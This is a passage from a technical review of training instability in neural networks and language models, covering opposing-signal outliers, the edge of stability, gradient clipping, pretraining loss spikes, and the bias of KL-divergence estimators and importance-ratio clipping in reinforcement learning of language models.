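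*Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) applies truncation to individual tokens when training a diffusion language model, which fills in missing tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In the early steps, the model has little context and gives some tokens a probability close to zero, and these tokens can dominate the loss. Discarding every token with a probability below 0.2 (a log loss above 1.61) reduced the average gradient size from 3,232 to 8.14.

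The paper's measure of token utility also fell, from 62% to 13%, which suggests that the rule discards a large share of the tokens, not just a few extreme ones. With a fixed threshold, nobody has to guess what share to trim, and the rule discards fewer tokens as the predictions improve. But a token below the threshold contributes no gradient, so its probability can rise only through what the model learns from other tokens.

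## Outlier examples in gradient descent

Outliers can affect the path of training even when they have little effect on which solution minimizes the objective. Two groups of unusual examples may pull the parameters in opposite directions, so their gradients almost cancel. A small parameter change in either direction then sharply raises the loss on one of the groups. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, found many such pairs in ordinary images and text.

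### Opposing signals

In their main experiment, they trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. Every step used the whole dataset, which ruled out random batches as a cause of instability. After each step, they looked for the images whose losses had risen or fallen the most, then sorted them into groups by eye.

Rosenfeld and Risteski found that the outlier groups came in pairs that shared a prominent feature but had different labels. They call such features "opposing signals". In one pair, all the images had a bright blue sky, but only one group showed planes. If the network links sky more strongly to planes, its loss falls on that group and rises by a similar amount on the other. Wheels and headlights are another example, since they can belong to a car or a truck. They found similar pairs in text when they trained the language model GPT-2 on web pages. For example,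 a colon may come before a new line or before the word "the", and writers differ on whether a full stop goes inside or outside a closing quotation mark.

Early in training, the network uses the sky to predict the label because this is the quickest way to reduce the loss. It settles where the gradients of the two groups nearly cancel. As training continues, the network becomes more sensitive to small changes in how it uses the sky, and its steps start to overshoot. One step makes "plane" more likely for every image with a sky, and the next makes it less likely. Each group's loss alternates between high and low, and the swings grow. The average loss hardly changes at first because the groups are a tiny part of the dataset, but eventually it spikes. The network then either relies less on the sky or jumps to a different region of parameter space.

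To check this account, Rosenfeld and Risteski showed the network a solid sky-coloured square during training. The network's predictions swung towards "plane" and back, as expected, and its internal response to the colour grew quickly before slowly declining.

The images in these groups also had much larger gradients and curvature than random images, partly because Rosenfeld and Risteski selected them by their changes in loss. But the selection did not require the images to share a feature. Sorting them by eye is subjective, and Rosenfeld and Risteski do not formally define an opposing signal. They do show the unsorted images for three kinds of network, so readers can judge the groups for themselves.

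### Curvature and the edge of stability

Whether a step overshoots depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes. If the curvature in some direction is $\lambda$, a step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=15$, the factor is −0.5, so the parameters cross to the other side of the minimum but end up closer to it. With $\lambda=25$, the factor is −1.5, and they move further away with each step. The parameters diverge in this way whenever $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$. The largest curvature in any direction, called the sharpness, tends to rise during training until it reaches this limit and then stay near it, which researchers call the edge of stability.

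Rosenfeld and Risteski use a small model to show how outliers could produce the rise. Its output is $c\,(b\cdot x+b_o\cdot x_o)$, where $x$ holds the ordinary features and $x_o$ is the outlier feature. The outlier feature is zero except on a small share $p$ of the examples, where it is large and equally likely to be positive or negative. The correct answer is higher on all of these examples, whatever the sign, so no value of $b_o$ helps one half without harming the other. Apart from a constant, the loss is

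$$L=\tfrac12\|c\,b-\beta\|^2+\tfrac12\,\alpha\,c^2\|b_o\|^2,$$

where $\beta$ contains the correct weights for the ordinary features and $\alpha$ is the squared size of the outlier feature averaged over all examples. A feature with a squared size of 10,000 on one example in 1,000 has the same $\alpha$, 10, as a feature with a squared size of 100 on one example in ten. The rare feature therefore affects training just as much as the common one.

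The best solution ignores the outlier feature by setting $b_o=0$. A training step changes $b_o$ to $(1-\eta\alpha c^2)\,b_o$, so with $\eta=0.1$, $\alpha=10$ and $c=1$, one step sets $b_o$ to zero. But when $\beta$ is large, the network has to increase $c$ to fit the ordinary features, which also increases the curvature $\alpha c^2$. If $c^2$ reaches 2.5 and stays there, each step multiplies $b_o$ by −1.5, and a weight of 0.001 grows to about 3.3 in 20 steps. The outliers therefore determine whether training is stable, even though they contribute nothing to the gradient of $b_o$ at $b_o=0$.

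Rosenfeld and Risteski proved that, in training with infinitely small steps, the sharpness first falls and then rises to at least $\tfrac58\|\beta\|\alpha$ if $\alpha$ is large enough. Their evidence for the oscillation that follows comes only from simulations and real networks, and they describe the link between opposing signals and the edge of stability as a conjecture.

The oscillation might also be useful. When Rosenfeld and Risteski trained an 11-layer network with a very small learning rate, keeping it away from the edge of stability, its response to features such as sky kept growing. At an ordinary learning rate, the response slowly shrank once oscillation began. When the network relies too much on the sky, the group of examples whose loss rises has the larger gradient, which pushes the network to rely on the sky less. Rosenfeld and Risteski suggest that this could help explain why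 networks trained with very small learning rates often generalize poorly.

### Later tests of which examples benefit

*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the edge of stability more directly. The researchers trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When training reached the edge, they copied the network and halved the copy's learning rate, which doubled the limit on sharpness and took the copy away from the edge. They then compared the two networks' losses on four groups of 50 images: typical images, images near the boundary between the classes, typical images with the wrong label, and outliers made by moving typical images far away from the other class.

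The loss fell faster on the outliers and mislabelled images at the edge of stability, and faster on the typical and boundary images away from it. The learning rate therefore changed which examples the network learned, as well as how fast it learned overall.

Most of this advantage disappeared when Kwag and colleagues moved each outlier the same distance in a random direction instead of a shared one, and the group's influence on the sharpest direction fell by a factor of ten. This supports Rosenfeld and Risteski's emphasis on shared features. But these outliers had correct labels, and their position agreed with those labels, so outliers can dominate the curvature without contradicting each other.

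Gradients also have to stay large for the advantage to last. They stayed large with squared error but shrank with log loss once the network was confident about the outliers, and only the mislabelled images still benefited. The effect weakened with more classes, so it may be small in a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

Conflict between examples is not limited to outliers. Rosenfeld and Risteski found that about half of all training images rose in loss at any given step. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how far such rises and falls cancel in language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in token $i$'s loss over some period of training, their measure is

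$$D=1-\frac{\left|\sum_i\Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i|\Delta\ell_i|}.$$

The measure $D$ is 0 if all the token losses move in the same direction and 1 if their changes cancel completely. Early in training, progress slowed abruptly as $D$ rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself makes overall progress ten times slower. The typical size of the changes fell by only a third. Because $D$ includes every token, it doesn't show whether a few extreme ones cause most of the cancellation.

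### Heavy-tailed gradient noise and Adam

Ordinary training uses minibatches, which add another source of instability. Gradient noise is the difference between a minibatch's gradient and the gradient over all the data. If it is heavy-tailed, an occasional batch has an enormous gradient. Suppose that 99 of the 100 examples in a batch have a gradient of 1 for some parameter and the last has a gradient of −10,000. The batch average is about −99. If the average is normally 1, this step undoes the previous 99. When the noise has infinite variance, the expected squared distance from the best parameters is infinite after one step, however small the learning rate.

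*High-Probability Convergence of Clipped SGD under Heavy-Tailed Noise and (L₀,L₁)-Smoothness* (2025) notes that earlier researchers observed heavy-tailed gradient noise when training the language model BERT. One possible source is word frequency, since a few words are very common and most are rare, as *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) points out.

Researchers have disagreed about whether this noise explains the success of Adam, the usual method for training language models. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square:

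$$m\leftarrow\beta_1m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad v\leftarrow\beta_2v+(1-\beta_2)g^2,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt v$ shortens the steps of parameters whose gradients have recently been large. (The formula leaves out a correction for the first few steps.) Rosenfeld and Risteski describe two earlier papers with opposite conclusions. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2020 that Adam works well because it handles heavy-tailed noise. Kunstner and colleagues found in 2023 that Adam keeps its advantage with very large batches, whose gradients have little noise.

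Rosenfeld and Risteski think opposing signals can reconcile these results. A larger batch averages out random noise, but it still contains both groups of sky images, and the steep valley between them remains. In their small test, plain gradient descent bounced from one side of the valley to the other, while Adam moved smoothly along one side.

They also built a simpler optimizer that takes a fixed-size step for each parameter whose gradient exceeds a threshold and an ordinary gradient step for the rest. It matched Adam on CIFAR-10 with networks of 56 and 110 layers. The ordinary steps applied to 70% to 80% of the parameters, but changing their learning rate by seven orders of magnitude, or setting it to zero, made no visible difference, so the remaining minority of parameters determined the result. The experiment doesn't show that outlier examples caused those parameters' large gradients,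 and the comparison on GPT-2 covered only the early part of training.

### Gradient clipping

A more direct way to limit extreme steps is to cap the length of the gradient:

$$\mathrm{clip}_c(g)=g\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{c}{\|g\|}\right).$$

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient whose length $\|g\|$ exceeds $c$ to length $c$ and keeps its direction. With $c=1$, the extreme batch above would undo one ordinary step instead of 99. Clipping probability ratios in reinforcement learning and clipping individual terms in distillation are separate techniques.

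Language-model training normally clips the average gradient of the whole batch. The alternative is to clip each example's gradient before averaging:

$$\text{batch: }\ \mathrm{clip}_c\Big(\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}g_i\Big),\qquad\text{per example: }\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\mathrm{clip}_c(g_i).$$

Suppose 99 examples each have a gradient of length 1 in the same direction, and one outlier has a gradient of length 1,000 perpendicular to theirs. The table shows the resulting step in each direction with $c=1$, before multiplying by the learning rate.

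| Method | Ordinary examples' direction | Outlier's direction |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0.99 | 10 |
| Clip the batch | 0.099 | 0.995 |
| Clip each example | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Clipping the batch gradient makes the step shorter, but the outlier still determines its direction, and the other 99 examples have only a tenth of their usual effect. Clipping each example's gradient limits the outlier's contribution to $c/|B|$, or 0.01 here. Training with differential privacy, which restricts what a model can reveal about any one example, uses per-example clipping for this reason. Per-example clipping requires the length of every example's gradient, which ordinary training does not calculate.

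Both methods can also push training in the wrong direction. If nine examples have a gradient of 1 and a tenth has a gradient of −19, the true average is −1, but clipping each example at 1 gives an average of $(9-1)/10=0.8$, which has the opposite sign. If training instead uses random batches of two and clips each batch's average gradient at 1, four-fifths of the batches miss the outlier and have a gradient of 1. The rest have a gradient of −9, which clipping reduces to −1, so the average step is 0.6, which also has the wrong sign. This may be an improvement if the outlier is a corrupted example, but if it is a genuine penalty, like the penalties on the direct translator's slow inputs, clipping can reverse the preference just as trimming does.

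A higher clipping threshold reduces the bias from clipping but lets larger fluctuations through, as does a higher cap in Huber's loss. *High-Probability Convergence of Clipped SGD* notes that theoretical guarantees often use a threshold that grows with the number of steps. *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2026) sets the threshold from the noise's tail, the number of steps and the allowed probability of failure. Its guarantee bounds a sum that grows quadratically with the gradient's length below the threshold and linearly above it, so the guarantee is weaker where gradients are large.

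Clipping can hurt performance when the noise is light-tailed. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* reports a synthetic test in which plain gradient descent did best with no added noise, but clipping and adaptive methods did much better than it with heavy-tailed noise.

### Loss spikes in language-model pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model, when the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The loss sometimes jumps suddenly and may not recover. To identify these spikes, *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, subtracts the median of recent losses from each loss and divides the result by a median-based measure of typical variation. It counts a score above 5 as a spike.

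*K2-Horizon* (2026) applies the same definition to a successor with 375 billion parameters. In the first half of its pretraining, half of the spikes in the final run lasted four steps or fewer, but the median spike reached a score of about 17 and the largest about 950. Clipping the batch gradient at 1.0 throughout training affected only 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second, and spikes still occurred in both.

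The simplest explanation for a loss spike is a batch of bad data, such as garbled text. Google's engineers tested this after seeing about 20 spikes while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. They replayed the same batches from different checkpoints (saved copies of the model), and the spikes did not recur, as Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. If the batches contributed at all, they did so only in combination with a particular state of the model or optimizer.

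Other evidence also suggests that particular data do not fully explain spikes. In *AdaGC* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues resumed a run with the same data and random seed and avoided a spike, apparently because of tiny random differences in the arithmetic. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports spikes in training chemistry models that could not be traced to particular data either, but none in networks with fewer than ten layers.

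The K2-Horizon run is harder to interpret. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18. An automatic loss monitor kept restarting the run from step 199,500. Over ten restarts, five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within a few steps of it. Restarting from step 196,000 then got the run past the same point safely. If the replays used the same batches, bad data alone can't explain the spike, since a model with a slightly different history got through them without one. The repeated failures could mean that those batches were unusually difficult, or that the model at step 199,500 was already close to instability.

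Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters at high learning rates to provoke loss spikes, and examined the losses on individual tokens. A few tokens with losses above 100 accounted for most of each short spike. In the worst case, the model had to complete the word "Commandery" after "The Command". It put nearly all of its probability on a different ending, "ible", and had a loss of 610. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma and kept the same target, the loss fell to 12.7. The text was unusual but not corrupt, and a model in a normal state would have had a far smaller loss.

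Adding gains to the network also prevented these short spikes. Gains are adjustable factors by which some networks multiply their internal signals after rescaling them to a standard size at each layer. In five pairs of runs with matched random seeds, all the networks without gains had spikes and all those with gains trained smoothly.

The optimizer's state can also make training unstable. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025), a small language model had seven loss spikes. Before each one, Adam's average of squared gradients $v$ had been shrinking at almost exactly the rate $\beta_2$, because recent gradients had added very little to it. Adam divides by $\sqrt v$, so its steps grew until training became unstable. Lowering $\beta_2$, which makes the average respond faster, reduced the spikes. *COPUS* (2026) describes a similar delay, in which $v$ still reflects earlier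 gradients when the batch size and learning rate rise together.

Spikes can also occur without unusual data. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) produced them by raising the learning rate or shrinking the batches partway through training. Chen and colleagues describe a different failure, which develops slowly late in training and is permanent. The model's scores for all possible next tokens drift upwards together, which would be harmless in exact arithmetic but causes growing rounding errors. In a test with five random seeds, models that calculated these scores with 16-bit numbers failed, but those that used 32-bit numbers stayed stable.

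### Remedies for loss spikes

PaLM's engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each loss spike and skipped the batches around it. Skipping batches works less well if the model's state is part of the cause. When Chen and colleagues skipped every batch with an extreme loss and restored the earlier optimizer state, new spikes soon followed. Masking the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the major spikes, but the model then learned less well overall, evidently because high-loss tokens contain useful information even when they dominate the loss.

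*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, describes a way to handle spikes without discarding data. When a spike occurs, the method skips the update, randomly returns the batch's examples to later batches, and lowers the learning rate if the spike continues. The developers report that test scores improved more steadily. This approach makes sense if the same text is harmless at another point in training.

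Adaptive clipping tries to prevent spikes by adjusting the threshold during training. Kumar, Owen and colleagues (2025), in *ZClip*, explain why a fixed threshold of 1 can fail. If gradients have an average length of 0.8 early in training, the threshold catches a gradient of 1.2. Later the average may be 0.2, and a gradient of 0.9 passes unchanged although it is 4.5 times the average. ZClip instead keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the gradient's length and acts when a gradient is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If it is $z$ standard deviations above, its new length is

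$$\mu+\frac{2.5^2}{z}\,\sigma,$$

so more extreme gradients end up shorter. With $\mu=0.2$ and $\sigma=0.1$, a gradient of 0.9 has $z=7$ and shrinks to about 0.29. In a test with a high learning rate, a model with a billion parameters diverged both without clipping and with a fixed threshold, but trained steadily with ZClip.

Wang and colleagues' AdaGC sets a separate threshold for each block of parameters, because one block's gradient can be extreme while the total looks normal. Each threshold is 1.04 times the running average of that block's gradient length. Wang and colleagues counted a loss as a spike if it was at least ten standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000 losses.

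| Model | Steps | Spikes, fixed threshold | Spikes, ZClip | Spikes, AdaGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 9,000 | 3 | not reported | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19,000 | 54 | 8 | 1 |
| Mixtral 8×1B | 36,000 | 52 | not reported | 0 |
| ERNIE 10B-A1.4B | 21,000 | 2 | not reported | 0 |

On Qwen3-1.7B, AdaGC also raised the average score on standard tests from 48.4% to 50.4%. ZClip removed most of the spikes but left the score at 48.4%, so removing spikes does not necessarily improve a model. AdaGC's threshold is only 4% above the average, so it probably shortens many ordinary gradients as well as extreme ones, which may account for some of its benefit.

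Both methods clip gradients only after averaging them over the batch. They can make a step shorter, and AdaGC can also change the balance between blocks of parameters, but neither limits how much of the step comes from a single example.

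## KL penalties in the reinforcement learning of language models

Reinforcement learning usually penalizes a language model for its KL divergence from a reference model. Computing the exact divergence at one position requires both models' probabilities for every possible next token, which takes a lot of memory, so most programs estimate it from the one token the model wrote. With some estimators, a token that the trained model has almost stopped producing can add a penalty hundreds of times larger than the true divergence.

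### Three estimators

Let $\pi$ be the trained model's probability for the token it wrote, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model's probability for the same token, and $w=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, set out three estimators that practitioners still use:

$$k_1=-\log w,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log w)^2,\qquad k_3=w-1-\log w.$$

$k_1$ is the log-ratio from the definition of the KL divergence. Its average over the model's own tokens is the divergence, but *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that it is known for high variance and can be negative. $k_2$ is never negative, but its average is not the KL divergence. $k_3$ adds $w-1$ to $k_1$. Because $w$ averages to 1 over the model's own tokens, $k_3$ has the same average as $k_1$, and it is never negative.

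The extra term reduces noise when the two models are similar. If the trained model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the reference model gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the standard deviation of $k_1$ is 0.1 and that of $k_3$ is 0.0003. The table covers models that are far apart.

| | "yes" | "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model's probability | 0.999 | 0.001 | |
| Reference model's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
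| $k_1$ | 0.69 | −6.2 | 0.685 |
| $k_2$ | 0.24 | 19.3 | 0.259 |
| $k_3$ | 0.19 | 493 | 0.685 |

Both estimators are unbiased, but $k_3$ is now much noisier, with a standard deviation of 15.6 against 0.22 for $k_1$. The model writes "no" only once in a thousand times, yet "no" accounts for 72% of the average of $k_3$. About 90% of batches of 100 samples don't include a "no" and give an estimate of 0.19, while a batch with one "no" gives about 5.1.

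### Unbiased values and unbiased gradients

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, and an estimator with the right average value can have the wrong average gradient. Changing the parameters changes the penalty on each token, and it also changes how often the model writes that token. A program that differentiates the estimate on a fixed sample captures only the first effect. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what each estimator does when a program uses it as a loss in this way. Each gradient is a coefficient times the gradient of the token's log-probability:

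| Loss | Coefficient | Coefficient for "no" | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | $1$ | 1 | zero |
| $k_2$ | $-\log w$ | −6.2 | correct |
| $k_3$ | $1-w$ | −499 | that of the KL with the two models swapped |

A negative coefficient means that training raises the token's probability. Both $k_2$ and $k_3$ move "no" back towards the reference model, but $k_3$ pushes 80 times as hard. $k_1$ gives every token the same coefficient, and their effects cancel on average, so it adds noise without any penalty. Only $k_2$ has an unbiased gradient, although its value is biased.

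The coefficient of −499 comes from an unbiased estimate of a different gradient, that of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the forward KL. The forward KL is large when the trained model rarely produces something that the reference model produces often, as with "no" here. Tang and Munos point out that the whole effect comes from the term $w-1$, which was included only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any number $\lambda$ leaves the average value of the estimator unchanged, but multiplies the strength of the penalty by $\lambda$.

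The swap also changes which model maximizes the training objective. Suppose the reference model gives a right and a wrong answer equal probability, the reward is 1 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one, and $\beta=0.1$. The best model gives the wrong answer about once in 22,000 times under the intended penalty and about once in 21 under the forward KL.

Tang and Munos confirmed the pattern in small experiments where they could calculate the exact gradient. When they minimized the divergence alone, it rose with $k_1$ as the loss, presumably because the parameters drifted at random, and fell more slowly with $k_3$ than with the correct gradient. When they added a reward, larger samples brought the correct method closer to the best model, but the error with $k_3$ levelled off at a higher value. They found the faulty losses in several open-source projects and in the pseudocode for Group Relative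 Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training reasoning models.

They also found that a loss treating each token separately gives only part of the gradient of the whole text's divergence, even with $k_2$. The divergence is a sum over the text's tokens, and such a loss ignores each token's effect on what the model writes later.

### Stale samples and DeepSeek's correction

When the model trains on samples from its current version, the rarity of "no" compensates for its large coefficient. But generating text is slow, so programs often use one batch for several updates. By the later updates, the samples come from an older version of the model. Suppose the older version gave "no" a probability of 0.1 and the current one gives it 0.001. "No" then makes up a tenth of the samples instead of a thousandth, and each one still has a coefficient of −499. The average of $k_3$ is 49.5,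 although the true divergence is still 0.685. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the result no longer estimates either KL divergence on such samples.

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI describes the same problem in training its own models. When the current model gives a sampled token a far lower probability than the reference model does, the gradient of $k_3$ gives the token a disproportionately large weight with no upper limit. DeepSeek reports that the resulting noisy updates accumulate, degrade the quality of later samples and make training unstable. Its remedy is to multiply $k_3$ by the importance ratio

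$$r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

the current model's probability for the token divided by that of the version that wrote it. Since $r$ also depends on the parameters, its gradient cancels the exploding part of $k_3$'s, and the coefficient becomes $r\,k_1$. For "no", $r$ is 0.01 and the coefficient falls from −499 to −0.062. One sample in ten at −0.062 has the same total effect as one in a thousand at −6.2, which is what $k_2$ gives on fresh samples.

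The correction was one of several changes that DeepSeek made to stabilize training, so its separate effect is hard to judge. Another change concerns rare tokens. DeepSeek's models generate text with top-p sampling, which leaves out the least likely tokens so that they never become training targets. DeepSeek applies the same exclusions when calculating the current model's probabilities. It also found that in some domains, such as mathematics, a weak KL penalty or none can work better.

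Another repair is an option in the training library verl that reports the value of $k_3$ but uses the gradient of $k_2$. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that this gradient is unbiased only on fresh samples, though its bias on stale ones is generally smaller than that of $k_1$ or $k_3$. In the stale example, the combined pull on "no" would be 100 times too strong with $k_2$ and about 8,000 times too strong with $k_3$.

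Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, reduce the reliance on sampling by calculating the divergence exactly for the most probable tokens and using a sampled token only for the rest. A token in the exact part is then always weighted by its probability, instead of counting fully on the rare occasions when the model writes it. Their method raised a small model's score on a set of olympiad mathematics problems from 50.8% to 53.9%, but it also replaced the fixed reference model with a moving average of the trained one, so the estimator may explain only part of the gain.

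### Comparing the estimators in training

A program can also treat the estimate as a fixed number and subtract it from the reward. Training then makes tokens with a high penalty less likely and tokens with a negative penalty more likely. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared both placements for $k_1$ and $k_3$ in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with fresh samples and four values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1.

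| Estimator | Placement | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | reward | correct | stable, best scores |
| $k_1$ | loss | zero | unstable at several values of $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ | reward | biased | partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ | loss | biased | stable, lower scores |

Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse with $k_3$ in the reward to high bias and variance, but the yes/no example suggests a more specific reason. With $\beta=0.05$, writing "no" lowers the reward by about 25, while a correct answer earns only 1. Training therefore makes "no" even rarer, although the penalty is meant to make it more common. With $k_1$ in the reward, "no" earns a bonus of 0.31, which encourages it as intended. On average, putting $k_3$ in the reward gives the correct gradient minus the gradient of the forward KL, and in this example the forward KL gradient is 72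 times larger than the correct one.

At $\beta=0.05$, Qwen2.5-7B scored on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics with $k_1$ in the reward than with $k_3$ in the loss, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For the Llama model, the relative gains were 16% and 4%. The two setups differ in two ways, since $k_3$ in the loss swaps the models in the KL and also ignores a token's effect on later ones. Zhang and Ba argue that ignoring those effects is an advantage when models reason at length, because otherwise each token is penalized for the divergence of everything that follows. The comparison can't test this argument because it doesn't separate the two differences.

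Shah and colleagues then trained on stale samples, generated by versions of the model up to 20 steps old. All four setups have biased gradients under these conditions. The same two setups remained stable, and in some runs they prevented a collapse that occurred without a KL penalty. So a KL penalty can help keep training stable on stale data even when its gradient is biased, as long as the gradient still points in a reasonable direction.

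In diffusion language models, $k_3$ did much worse. These models don't give each token a probability based on the text before it, so *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) estimates the log-probability of the whole text and applies the KL penalty to that. Over hundreds of tokens, the two models' log-probabilities can easily differ by 20. $k_2$ is then 200, but $k_3$ is about 485 million if the reference model's log-probability is higher.

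Ou and colleagues trained a model to solve Sudoku puzzles with each estimator. With $k_3$, the reward stayed low throughout. With $k_1$, it rose at first, fluctuated violently and fell to zero midway through training. With $k_2$, it improved steadily and ended highest. The failure of $k_1$ would be expected, since its average gradient as a loss is zero. The contrast with Shah and colleagues' stable runs suggests that using $k_3$ as a loss is much riskier for whole texts than for single tokens. Summing log-ratios before taking the exponential can turn many small differences into one enormous term.

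### Concentrating the change on a short answer

A KL penalty summed over tokens can also affect where in a text the model's predictions change. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied training without correct answers. The model solves a problem several times, and each solution earns a reward if its final answer matches the most common one. In the experiments, accuracy improved at first, then fell sharply as models began giving the same answer to whole batches of different problems.

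Their paper, from August 2026, includes a lemma about the role of the KL penalty in this collapse. The penalty is the sum of $k_3$ over all the tokens, and $k_3$ is positive wherever the two models assign a token different probabilities. Changing the model's reasoning therefore adds to the penalty at many more tokens than changing only its final answer. Since the reward depends only on the answer, the model can gain a large reward for a small penalty by concentrating the change there.

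The proof counts the positions that change but doesn't compare their penalties. Suppose the answer is a single token and its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.99. When the model writes that token, $k_3$ is 3.6. If 500 reasoning tokens each become 10% more likely instead, their penalties add up to only 2.2. The shortcut of changing the answer directly therefore has a smaller penalty only if the alternative requires substantial changes to the reasoning. But 3.6 is still a small penalty for replacing nearly all of a model's answers. It is small because $k_3$ is huge only for the answers that the model has abandoned, which it hardly ever writes.

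To remedy this, Ye and colleagues exclude the answer's tokens from the gradient, so the reward can change only the reasoning and formatting. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% on nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for the best checkpoint from majority voting and 43.9% for training with correct answers. The method also replaces the yes-or-no vote with a reward proportional to an answer's frequency, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty, so the result supports the remedy more than the lemma.

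### Importance ratios and clipping

The importance ratio appears in the reward part of the objective too, where it also corrects for stale samples. GRPO writes several responses to each prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage $A$, which is positive if the response scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. Like the older method PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), it then maximizes

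$$\min\big(r\,A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function restricts $r$ to the given range. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token in a good response stops contributing to the gradient once it is more than 20% likelier than when the model wrote it. A token in a bad response stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. Clipping does not limit every extreme term, though. If a token in a bad response has become 100 times likelier, the minimum selects the unclipped value and the token keeps its weight of 100.

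A limit on $k_3$ between the old and new models has a similar effect. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) shows that the limit amounts to clipping the ratio to a range that extends further above 1 than below. For example, a limit of 0.023 allows ratios from 0.8 to about 1.23.

Extreme ratios come mostly from low-probability tokens. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) derives that after a small update, the variance of the ratio is roughly proportional to $(1-\pi)^2$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability when the model sampled it. A token with probability 0.01 has about 98 times the variance of one with probability 0.9. Measured ratios followed the formula closely and had many outliers among the low-probability tokens.

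These rare tokens dominate the gradient when samples are fresh, but when samples are stale, clipping removes so many of them that common tokens dominate instead. The paper uses this reversal to explain why two research groups improved training in opposite ways. One group made two updates per batch and reduced the influence of rare tokens, while the other made 16 and concentrated on uncertain tokens, which tend to be rare.

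### What causes training to collapse

In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the two uses of the importance ratio, which are weighting the gradient and deciding which tokens to clip. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on an arithmetic puzzle with two updates per batch. Training was almost as stable without the weight, but became very unstable without the clipping. With one variant of GRPO, however, it stayed stable for 300 steps even without clipping.

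They also trained with one update per batch. The samples then always come from the current policy, so every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. Training improved at first but later collapsed, so a run can collapse even when no ratio is extreme.

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (May 2026), Tian, Xie and Wei ran a more detailed experiment with very stale samples, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 1,024 updates per batch instead of the typical four. The usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 removed a growing share of the tokens, and accuracy levelled off early. A range of 0 to 5 let the model learn quickly, but then training collapsed. Before the collapse, the average ratio for tokens in bad responses dropped sharply, whereas in stable runs it stayed near 1.

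The obvious suspects were the tokens with the most extreme ratios. Tian and colleagues called a token a trigger if it was in a bad response and its ratio had fallen below a tiny threshold, such as 0.0001. They then removed different parts of the bad responses from the gradient:

| Tokens removed | Result |
|---|---|
| None | collapse |
| All triggers | collapse |
| Everything after the first trigger, except other triggers | stable |
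| Everything after the first trigger | stable |
| The whole response | stable |

Trimming the outliers fails here because the ratio weights each token's gradient. A trigger with a ratio of 0.0001 already has a ten-thousandth of its normal weight, so removing it changes little. The tokens after it can have ratios near 1 and keep their full weight, although they follow a passage that the current model would almost never write. An exact correction would multiply each token's ratio by those of all the tokens before it, which would shrink the later tokens' weight to a ten-thousandth as well, but GRPO uses only each token's own ratio. The outliers are useful mainly as a sign that the tokens after them may have too much weight, even if those tokens' own ratios look normal.

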